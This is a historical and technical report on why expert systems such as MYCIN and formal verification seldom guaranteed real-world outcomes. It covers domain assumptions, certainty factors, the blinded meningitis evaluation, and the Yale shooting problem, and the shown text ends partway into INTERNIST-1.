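# Why expert systems and formal verification rarely gave guarantees about real-world requirements

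## What a guarantee about a real system requires

Expert systems and formal verification are two branches of computing that took shape in the 1960s. Their developers hoped to make computers dependable by writing down, in explicit logic, what the machines should do. Both branches produced working technology, but they rarely produced guarantees of the outcomes people wanted, such as a patient receiving the right drug or a road being clear when a train crosses it. Whether this assessment is fair depends on what such a guarantee would have to contain.

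An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules taken from human specialists. The rules mostly take the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". They are kept in a rule base, separate from the program that applies them, so in principle a specialist can read and correct them without touching the code. Historians usually trace expert systems back to DENDRAL, a project that began at Stanford in 1965, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg set out to have a computer work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Their group came to think that the performance of such a program depended far more on its knowledge of chemistry than on any general method of reasoning. This led to great hopes of turning the knowledge of scarce specialists into rules, a process known as knowledge acquisition, and copying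 those rules to every place that lacked a specialist. The corresponding worry was brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail abruptly and without warning on cases that the people who wrote its rules did not foresee.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a formal specification. A proof covers all of a program's behaviour, whereas testing only samples it. In the early 1960s, John McCarthy argued that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of debugging them, and that a computer should check the proofs. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 published methods for reasoning about a program step by step, and by the early 1970s, according to Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, researchers were verifying programs with the help of theorem provers. Much of the work now happens in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq or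 Isabelle, which mechanically check proofs that people write. In model checking, which is more automatic, a tool explores all the states of a finite model to see whether a property always holds.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Being certain about a program is not enough to be certain about what will happen when someone runs it. The standard account of this gap comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on it together at AT&T in the 1990s.

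A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements entirely in the machine's environment. The customer for a lift wants the car to come when somebody presses the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do at its boundary with the world, where the two share signals and sensor readings. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that the argument for the requirement depends on but the system does not enforce. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is good enough. The program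 controls the car only indirectly, so if the assumptions about motors and shafts are wrong, the car stops somewhere else.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use a zoo turnstile to show how a requirement becomes a specification. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, which they express as a requirement that entries never outnumber coins. A programmer cannot implement this directly, because the computer gets a signal when a visitor starts to push the barrier and when a coin drops, but not when the visitor is actually inside. It also cannot make anyone pay, since it can only lock and unlock the barrier. The derivation therefore relies on two facts about the turnstile, that a locked barrier will not move and that every entry takes its own push. Given these facts, the requirement becomes an instruction the computer can follow, roughly "keep the barrier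 locked whenever pushes have caught up with coins". Jackson and Zave conclude that a proper specification mentions only events the machine shares with the world, constrains only events the machine controls, and never depends on the future.

Some requirements can't be met by any program with the equipment available. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment doesn't detect which passenger got out, so no program can do this.

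The whole account fits in one line:

W, S ⊢ R

Here W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the sign ⊢ means that R follows from what stands to its left. (*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Zave and Jackson, 1997), as quoted in Jureta (2015), *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, uses K, for domain knowledge, where others write W; Jackson himself preferred E.) Jackson adds that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact the argument relies on belongs in W, where someone can examine it.

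A companion relation covers the inside of the box:

M, P ⊢ S

M describes the computer and P is the program, and together they must satisfy the specification. This second line comes from the condensed version of the framework that, as Zave recounts, she and Jackson published with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000. Because S appears in both lines, people who understand lifts can argue from S to R without knowing anything about the program, while programmers can argue from P to S without knowing how lifts work. Program proof in the tradition of Floyd and Hoare deals with the second line. People can also prove the first line formally, and some do, since (as Wayne points out) languages for describing designs can also describe human behaviour and a program's surroundings.

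### A level crossing

For example, a railway crossing might have a sensor on the track, a barrier at the road, and a small computer, called the controller, that connects them. The figures are illustrative.

- Requirement: no car is on the crossing when a train reaches it.
- Specification: the controller sends the signal to lower the barrier within 5 seconds of the sensor's firing.
- Domain assumptions: the sensor fires at least 30 seconds before the train arrives; the barrier is down within 10 seconds of the signal and stays down; no car drives on after that, and any car already on the crossing clears it within 12 seconds.

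Raising the barrier again takes a separate argument. Counting from when the sensor fires, the signal goes out by second 5, the barrier is down by second 15, and the last car is off by second 27. The train comes at second 30 or later, so the requirement holds with at least three seconds to spare. The sum 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 is the entire proof of W, S ⊢ R. Suppose the programmers have also proved M, P ⊢ S, so that the controller cannot take longer than 5 seconds on the computer as described.

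Suppose the sensor stands 1,200 metres up the line from the crossing. A train at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) covers that distance in 30 seconds. A new timetable then introduces trains that run at 48 metres per second (about 173 km/h) and reach the crossing in 25 seconds. A car can still be on the crossing up to 27 seconds after the train passes the sensor, so for two seconds the train and the car can both be there.

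The proof is still valid. It showed that the crossing is clear in time *if* the sensor gives 30 seconds' warning. The program still meets its specification, and rerunning the proof checker would give the same pass. But W's assumption that the sensor gives that much warning failed, and nobody had proved that assumption or could have.

The failure may also go unnoticed, because the proof covers the worst case and most crossings are easier than that. If the controller normally takes one second and cars normally clear in four, the crossing is empty by second 15, and the fast trains may run for years without hitting anyone. An engineer who judged the crossing by its accident record would call it safe. The written assumption is more useful here than the record, because the people planning the timetable can check their new speed against it and work out what a repair would take. Moving the sensor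 out to 1,440 metres restores the 30 seconds. Tightening the specification from 5 seconds to 3 reduces the total to 25, which leaves no margin.

### Where the argument can break

Following the crossing from the wish to the running box turns up these places:

1. The written requirement may miss what people want. A barrier that comes down on the first day and never rises again satisfies the requirement above perfectly. At the zoo, Jackson and Zave count as an entry only an event in which somebody pushes the barrier fully home, so a visitor who vaults over it gets in free and leaves the arithmetic undisturbed.
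2. A domain assumption may be false, or may become false later, as with the fast train.
3. The requirement may not follow from the assumptions and the specification. An engineer who forgot about the cars already on the crossing would stop adding at 15 seconds and report a comfortable margin.
4. The assumptions may contradict one another or the specification. If one line has trains arriving at least 30 seconds after the sensor fires and another, by a slip, at most 20, then in ordinary logic every statement follows, including the requirement. The result is a vacuous proof, a valid proof of a statement that says nothing useful. Jureta's discussion makes clear why Zave and Jackson ask for a separate proof that assumptions and specification are consistent.
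5. The program may not do what the specification demands. This is the ordinary bug.
6. The computer may not behave as M describes, or the tool that checked the proof may itself contain an error. Both belong to the trusted base: everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it claims and that the proof itself does not check.

Mathematics can deal with faulty derivations, contradictions and bugs, but the rest needs some other kind of evidence. *A roadmap of problem frames research* (Cox, Hall and Rapanotti, 2005) states that validating a customer's requirement or a description of the world means checking it informally, because nothing stronger is available in an informal world. Jackson explains that engineers have built the computer so that its formal description can be trusted. There is no doubt about whether somebody struck a particular key, but there may be doubt about whether one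 car hit another. Any general statement about the environment is open to an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, the 12 seconds for clearing the crossing may not be enough if a car stalls, traffic backs up from the next junction, or a driver panics.

A correct derivation offers no protection against this. In an example by van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that an engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning speeds it up too, and the brake comes off with nobody wanting to drive anywhere. (He suspects a similar hidden assumption, about turning wheels, behind the landing accident at Warsaw.)

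Jackson advises building descriptions from the few things that people can recognise reliably, and accepting an approximation that is faithful enough. He does not conclude that guarantees about the world are impossible, which would go too far. The argument for a requirement is about as strong as the weakest assumption it needs, and assumptions differ a great deal in quality. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that hold by natural law, hypotheses that are only expected to hold (his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and expectations about how people will behave, which the machine cannot enforce. At the crossing, a maintenance crew can time the barrier every month, but nobody can check in the same way that no driver will swerve round it.

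Recent work on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act on their own, faces the same division. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes an agent's compliance with a contract, which a proof can establish, from safety in the world, and examines the assumptions under which compliance implies safety. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) argues that developers of older software could at least assume that the world would respond as designed to a correct command, but that this assumption is no longer adequate when the machine itself is probabilistic and works through ambiguous language. In proposals for AI with safety guarantees, W is called a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The formal S may come from autoformalisation, in which an AI model translates an informal statement of what people want into a formal specification.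 Even with these techniques, a proof cannot establish that W is true or that R is what anyone wanted.

### Why expert systems had so little to prove

Formal verification at least supplies one of the two relations. With an expert system it is usually hard to write down either.

For a program that sorts a list, the specification S is that no number is larger than the one after it, which can be stated without reference to the program. A program that advises on infections normally had no such statement, only the rules it ran on. If those rules serve as S, then M, P ⊢ S means only that the computer applies its rules as written. That is worth having, but it does not establish that the advice is right for the patient. Wayne illustrates the difficulty with the demand that a program tell parks from birds. A person can explain what that means by showing pictures, but the pictures are examples, and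 turning the idea behind them into a formal statement is a serious problem in its own right.

The rules also blur a distinction that Jackson and Zave carefully maintained, between what is true of the world and what the machine should make true. The rule "If the patient has these signs, conclude that this organism is the likely cause" is both a claim about disease and an instruction to a program. When the advice turns out wrong, the rule alone doesn't show whether the medical claim was false or the claim was true but the instruction did not fit the case.

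In most of the fields that attracted the builders of expert systems, the only available way to judge a program's answers was to compare them with expert opinion. Evaluators of MYCIN, Stanford's adviser on infections, gave it a set of cases and asked experts how far they agreed with its answers. Such a test provides real evidence, but only about a sample of cases, and it is no more reliable than the experts' own judgement. If the experts share an error, the program gets credit for repeating it, and if they disagree with one another, it is unclear what a perfect score would be. A few tasks could be checked directly. For example, if a program's job is to fit components into a cabinet, an engineer can check whether they fit without relying on expert opinion.

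### What counts as a practical guarantee

In the rest of this report, a practical guarantee means a claim about the real-world requirement that people can rely on in cases nobody has tried yet. The requirement and the assumptions must be written down, and there must be grounds for both relations, W, S ⊢ R and M, P ⊢ S, though these need not all be mathematical. Somebody must also keep checking that the assumptions still hold, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds the question of who takes responsibility for them and what happens when they fail. The guarantee need not be certain, so a crossing with a speed limit, a tested barrier and a small, stated chance of failure would qualify. A proof that the controller signals within 5 seconds is a guarantee about the controller, but it becomes one about the crossing only when the other conditions are met.

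A system can be useful without guaranteeing anything. A medical expert system that is right nine times in ten may be worth buying if a doctor reviews its answers, but it doesn't guarantee correct advice for any particular patient. A level crossing can have a strong safety guarantee and still be a bad product if its barrier is down for forty minutes of every hour.

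## How experts' knowledge was turned into rules

The best-documented attempt to put specialists' knowledge into rules is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Edward Shortliffe built the first version for his thesis in the early 1970s, with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two medical experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism causing an infection, and the group wanted a program that would choose about as well as a specialist. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers and some of the team's internal arguments, so readers can see where the rules came from and which parts worried the people who wrote them.

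### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN's Rule 036 is roughly that if an organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) reports that the rule base grew to about 500 rules.

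The program applied the rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the final question and working back to the facts. It collected every rule whose conclusion bore on the question, then treated each condition in those rules as a smaller question. It asked the doctor about a condition only when no rule could settle it. If the doctor didn't know, the program skipped the rule containing that condition.

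Van Melle gives the example of a patient whose blood culture had grown a Gram-positive organism. MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to the culture. The doctor typed WHY instead of answering, then typed it twice more, and the replies laid out the chain that had led to the question. From the top down, it went like this:

- The goal is to find out which organisms need treatment. By Rule 090, an organism whose identity is known needs treatment if it is causing significant disease.
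- By Rule 032, an organism from a normally sterile source, such as blood, is strong evidence of significant disease (0.9), provided it isn't a contaminant.
- By Rule 039, if penicillinase went into this blood culture, there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is a contaminant.

No rule could settle whether the laboratory had used penicillinase, so the program had to ask.

A whole consultation took about fifty questions. In another of van Melle's examples, the patient was Fred Braun, a feverish 55-year-old man whose blood culture had grown an unidentified Gram-negative rod. MYCIN listed four probable organisms, with *E. coli* first, and recommended 119 mg of gentamicin every eight hours because it covers all four.

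### Interviews and case reviews

The doctors who supplied the rules, Cohen and Axline, expressed certainty in words. They would say that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, and the team had to turn such phrases into certainty factors. The 1974 version of MYCIN prompted the user to type a new rule's conditions in near-English, then its conclusion, then a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10. It then printed its interpretation of the rule for approval.

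Most of the work followed a loop described in the chapter *Knowledge Engineering*. The specialist told a knowledge engineer (the person who translates expertise into rules) what to add or change. The engineer edited the rule base and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If it had, the two talked again. Otherwise the specialist tried new cases until the program got something wrong, and they repeated the process. The specialist only had to recognise bad advice on seeing it. The loop ended when the program had handled a substantial number of cases without trouble.

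Going through cases caught real mistakes. The team kept a library of test patients, ran them overnight and compared the advice before and after each change. They also counted how often each rule applied. Some rules never did, sometimes because they covered very rare circumstances or because someone had copied a condition wrongly. Others applied to cases where they should not have.

The group had expected specialists to be able to write new rules without looking at the existing ones or learning how the program combined them. In practice, some specialists needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to know how the new rule would affect the final answer. In February 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the team, asked her colleagues by e-mail whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system. Victor Yu, the physician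 writing the meningitis rules, replied that his rules at least came with guidelines. He thought a newcomer's addition to the older rules on blood infections would probably make the program malfunction.

Aikins also worried that defining certainty factors strictly would only invite disagreement. Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, had told her that even if the Stanford experts agreed on the right numbers, experts on the East Coast probably would not. Yu thought this was a reason to define them strictly, because the team needed to hear from doctors elsewhere who had contrary data. Yu seems right, but specialists at one hospital need not accept a rule base that satisfies those at another until someone settles the dispute, which a program can't do.

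MYCIN's certainty factors were also hard to dispute because they combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Pseudomonas* infections in burned patients are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so MYCIN's rules gave that organism extra weight to make sure the treatment covered it. A doctor reading the certainty factor could not tell how much each judgement had contributed.

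Feigenbaum called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The group removed MYCIN's medical rules and reused the remaining reasoning part, EMYCIN, for other subjects. But each new subject still needed its own specialists, whose time was scarce. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls that when he and John Boose planned a workshop on the problem in 1986, for about 40 people, they received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend.

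The Stanford group tried to shorten the loop with software. TEIRESIAS, their most ambitious tool, let a specialist trace a wrong answer to the faulty or missing rule and fix it on the spot. The group considered it a successful experiment, though the infectious disease specialists never used the complete program routinely. *Knowledge Engineering* acknowledges that the builders had underestimated the intellectual effort of making a good rule base and how much the specialist would need to know about the whole system.

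### Adding up uncertain evidence

Suppose two rules support the same conclusion, with certainty factors x and y. MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

Combining 0.6 and 0.5 this way gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between current belief and certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't change the total, which never exceeds 1.

Problems arise when the two rules rely on the same evidence. The sample rule in the 1974 dialogue has all three conditions of Rule 036 (Gram-negative, rod-shaped, grows without oxygen) and adds that the organism came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. Its author gave *Bacteroides* 0.9 based on all five facts. If both rules were in one rule base and both applied, the formula would give 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96, because it would count the three shared facts twice. EMYCIN could warn about this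 overlap because one rule's conditions contain the other's, but it could not detect that two differently worded rules depended on the same underlying fact.

Shortliffe's thesis already insisted that dependent pieces of evidence belong in a single rule. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, then showed that much of the scheme, which its inventors had offered as an alternative to probability theory, follows from ordinary probability once one assumes statistical independence. David Heckerman made the condition exact a decade later. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986, posted online in 2013) proves that, for certainty factors to have a probabilistic meaning, pieces of evidence that bear directly on a hypothesis H must be independent both when H is true and when it is false:

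P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same for not-H.

So among patients who have the infection, one finding must be equally common with or without the other, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it.

The error from wrongly assuming independence can be calculated using one of Heckerman's interpretations, in which a certainty factor of x means that the evidence is (1 + x)/(1 − x) times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A factor of 0.6 then means four times as likely, and 0.5 means three times. If a hypothesis starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a finding with a factor of 0.6 raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. A second, independent finding with a factor of 0.5 raises them to 12 to 9, or 57%. If the second finding merely repeats the first, belief should stay at 31%, but a program that assumes independence still reports 57%.

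Heckerman also found a fault in the original definition of certainty factors. The definition measured favourable evidence by the share of remaining doubt it removes, and unfavourable evidence by the share of existing belief it removes. Under this definition, the order of the findings can change the result. With a starting probability of 0.4, a favourable finding of 0.7 and an unfavourable one of −0.5, applying the favourable finding first raises the probability to 0.82 and then lowers it to 0.41. Applying the unfavourable one first lowers it to 0.2 and then raises it to 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula gives the same result in either order, so the numbers it combined can't have fitted the definition.

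Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, found an everyday example of the same problem in 1976. He wrote three rules about carrying an umbrella, each of which looked sensible alone: a forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain slightly (0.1), summer counts heavily against it (−0.9), and many clouds support it slightly (0.1). When all three were true, the formula gave −0.71. Clancey's own judgement was +0.5, because he doesn't expect clouds or a rain forecast in summer, so they mean much more then. Adjusting the individual numbers can't capture this. Someone has to think of writing a single rule that combines the facts.

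The faults mattered little in MYCIN's own field. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the certainty factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. With only 0, a third, two thirds and 1 allowed, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. With only 0, a half and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic usually covers several organisms, so the program could be wrong about which organism was most likely and still choose the right drug. Shortliffe had sketched a sounder scheme by January 1976, but the group never built it, largely because the program was already making good decisions.

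That was a reasonable choice for antibiotics, but the method spread well beyond them. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best.

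The lasting reply was the belief network, or Bayesian network. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* presents it as a representation similar to certainty factors, with a firm basis in probability theory. It is a diagram whose arrows usually run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. Two rules that restate one laboratory result would both lead back to the same point in the diagram, so the result counts once. But belief networks can require more numbers. A fact with five yes-or-no causes can need a table of 32 rows, where MYCIN would have needed five certainty factors. Some members of the MYCIN team had preferred their own scheme for this reason, since a specialist had to supply every additional number.

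### Skill that specialists cannot put into words

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't, which made the problem more fundamental than slow interviews. In his view, someone who has seen thousands of cases recognises the kind of situation and what it requires without checking a list of conditions. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that an expert pressed for rules falls back on the ones beginners use, so a program that applies them never becomes an expert.

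The anthropologist Diana Forsythe watched builders of expert systems at work. In her account, they treated knowledge as something individuals carry in their heads and can report when asked. Anthropologists, however, expect people's descriptions of their work to differ from what they do, and expect part of the knowledge to lie in habits shared with colleagues, which nobody thinks to mention in an interview.

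Gaines remembers a strong feeling in the mid-1980s, when companies were buying expert systems, that critics such as Dreyfus had been proved wrong. The knowledge engineers had better arguments than sales, including the case loop. A doctor who can't recite the rules for meningitis may still be able to say what the program missed when its recommendation is wrong, and enough of these corrections can bring out knowledge that no interview would. Van Melle adds that some experts felt the work had made their own decisions more consistent.

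The other argument was that a program needn't work the way an expert does. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group on whether they were modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and wanted a program that doctors could understand and whose decisions were as good as an expert's. This is a fair reply to the claim that experts don't use rules, but it doesn't address the knowledge that never came up in any case the specialist reviewed, and the critics' argument was stronger there.

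Developers could avoid interviewing experts by having programs learn from data. Meta-DENDRAL, an offshoot of the Stanford chemistry project, derived rules from examples in mass spectrometry, and a program named RX searched patient records for plausible associations. Gaines reports that by 2000 scientists were using rule induction (software that finds rules in databases) to study which chemicals cause cancer. *Knowledge Engineering* cautions that the terms in the records must be good enough for solving the problem. A learning program won't find what an experienced physician notices at the bedside if doctors and nurses never write it down.

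### The blinded evaluation of 1979

None of this shows how good the rules were. An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the assessors knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. For meningitis, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, hid which advice came from the program. Blinding was especially important here because Yu had written the meningitis rules.

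A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then judged the ten prescriptions for each case without knowing that a computer had written one of them.

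| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most assessors (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
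| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. It beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN was as good as the specialists than that it was better. That is still impressive for a 1970s program, and hard to reconcile with the idea that rules can produce only a beginner's performance.

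The 65% is harder to interpret because the assessors disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four assessors would have done the same, but the other four wanted a second drug and marked the advice unacceptable, so no prescription could have pleased all eight. A firmer test is whether the treatment covered the organism that the laboratory eventually found, and it produces a different ranking. The fifth faculty specialist, whom the assessors rated below the junior doctor, never missed a treatable organism, while the second-highest scorer missed one. But a doctor could pass this test by giving every patient several powerful drugs. The physicians who had treated these patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

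Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, and they reported wider testing on several hundred others. They chose the ten for variety and difficulty, so the score doesn't estimate how MYCIN would have done with the next ten patients to arrive. MYCIN also worked from summaries written by doctors who had already examined the patients and decided what was worth recording. That work involves much of the skill that Dreyfus and Forsythe discussed, and the study tested only the choice of drugs that came after it.

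MYCIN never went into routine use on hospital wards. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing more evaluation before doctors could use it routinely. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed doctors' acceptance, the effect on patients, cost and legal questions as unresolved. Later accounts mostly give practical reasons why the program was never adopted. A busy doctor had to answer dozens of questions at a terminal, often retyping what was already in the patient's notes, because MYCIN had no connection to the hospital's records. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if a doctor followed its advice and the patient was harmed.

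## Exceptions and cases the rules did not cover

A doctor who reads the rule "treat meningococcal meningitis with penicillin" can soon think of a patient it would harm. The rule needs an exception for people allergic to penicillin, another for resistant strains, and another for when the pharmacy has run out. No finite list of conditions makes an everyday rule safe, which John McCarthy called the qualification problem.

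John McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem with an old puzzle, *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. People solving the puzzle assume that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, but a program using ordinary logic can't infer either from the text. Adding "the boat doesn't leak" still leaves other possible problems to rule out. Adding "unless something prevents it" covers them all, but the rule then says only that the boat can cross unless it can't.

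The level-crossing engineers could write their few domain assumptions on one page. In a rule base, every rule depends on unwritten assumptions, and the system is brittle because the program cannot detect when one of them fails. An engineer commenting on Software Memories' *AI memories* recalls expert systems of the 1990s that diagnosed faults in computer networks and gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules. He worked for a competitor, so he isn't neutral, but the complaint was common.

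### Exceptions that collide

People can add exceptions as they discover them, but each exception is itself a rule and can conflict with others. Suppose a program has one rule to give chloramphenicol to patients who are allergic to penicillin, and another to avoid chloramphenicol in patients with bone marrow disease. Both rules are sensible, but a patient with both conditions needs a third, which somebody has to think of. Ten independent exceptions make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs to consider.

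The same engineer saw this happen at Digital Equipment Corporation, which used an expert system called XCON to configure its computers. In his account, a researcher would add new rules learned from a specialist, and the program would go into an endless loop. Finding the cause took hours. To stop the looping, the developers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, although a rule base was supposed to be attractive because nobody had to specify the order.

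### The Yale shooting problem

By around 1980, several researchers hoped to handle exceptions with a logic that could capture default reasoning, which means assuming a case is typical unless there is a sign that it isn't. A student who usually meets her adviser on Thursdays expects to meet him next Thursday, but drops that expectation if she hears he will be away. Ordinary logic can't represent this, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Logics that allow new facts to cancel conclusions are called nonmonotonic.

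McCarthy's approach to exceptions was circumscription. The rule writer labels exceptions "abnormal", and the logic assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. In *Circumscription* (1980, posted online in 1996), McCarthy called the resulting conclusions conjectures. They depend on the guess that the facts written down include all the relevant ones.

An early use for such logics was the frame problem, the need to state everything that an event does not change. If John wakes up and eats breakfast, ordinary logic can't conclude that he is still awake unless someone has added a rule that breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. With circumscription, one general rule was supposed to replace thousands of such rules. In 1986, *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, by Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale, tried this approach on a very short story. McDermott had helped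 to design one of the competing logics.

Their rules were:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and this event is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

With f for a fact, e for an event and s for a situation, rule 4 reads:

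T(f, s) and not AB(f, e, s) ⇒ T(f, RESULT(e, s))

In Hanks and McDermott's example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. No rule gives waiting any effect. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the person dies, but the logic also permitted an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives.

| Moment | Intended version | Version also permitted |
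|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

The unwanted version comes from reasoning backward from the shot. If nothing abnormal happens at the shot, the person survives, so by rule 3 the gun can't have been loaded then. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality.

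Circumscription rules out a version of events only if another version has fewer abnormalities and no new ones. Here each of the two versions has one abnormality, a different one in each, and no version has none. The logic therefore keeps both and supports only the conclusions they share, that the person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead afterwards.

Logicians already knew that default rules could conflict. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, the logic doesn't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott thought this was right, since the facts don't favour either answer. In the shooting story, however, everybody knows the answer, and the conflict comes from applying a single default rule at different moments. Hanks and McDermott got the same result for the story with two other nonmonotonic logics and with a different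 way of representing time.

Yoav Shoham proposed a fix, which was to prefer the version in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, because the alternative puts an abnormality earlier. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that whoever wrote the rules could state such a preference inside the logic. Hanks and McDermott replied that circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general addition that would pick out sensible conclusions, but now somebody had to work out those conclusions first and then find an axiom that produced them. They also doubted that the preference was always right, since after several years of waiting it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded.

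Reasoning backwards makes the weakness of preferring late abnormalities plainer. The researcher Henry Kautz imagined a man who parks his car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. The preference leads to the conclusion that the thief came at the last possible moment. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), took a different approach, in which whether something is abnormal cannot depend on how the situation arose. Shooting someone with a loaded gun then counts as an abnormality even if it never happens in the story, so supposing that the gun unloads itself adds an abnormality without avoiding one.

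In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that ordinary logic is enough in many cases. For each fact, whoever writes the axioms lists every event that can change it and states that the list is complete. The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was a loading, or the gun was already loaded and the event wasn't one that empties it. Waiting isn't on the list, so it can't unload the gun. This solves the shooting problem, but someone has to guarantee that the list is complete. If a friend quietly takes out the cartridges during the wait, the person survives even though the proof that the shot kills them is still valid. Logicians had largely solved the frame problem, but not the qualification problem.

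### Hard cases in medicine

Most builders of expert systems never used these logics and relied on longer lists instead. The best measurements of how much these lists covered come from medicine.

The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers developed the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that after 15 person-years of work, the program had profiles of over 500 diseases and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. Each profile recorded how strongly a finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. The program scored each disease by adding points for the findings it explained and subtracting points for expected findings that were absent and findings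 it left unexplained.

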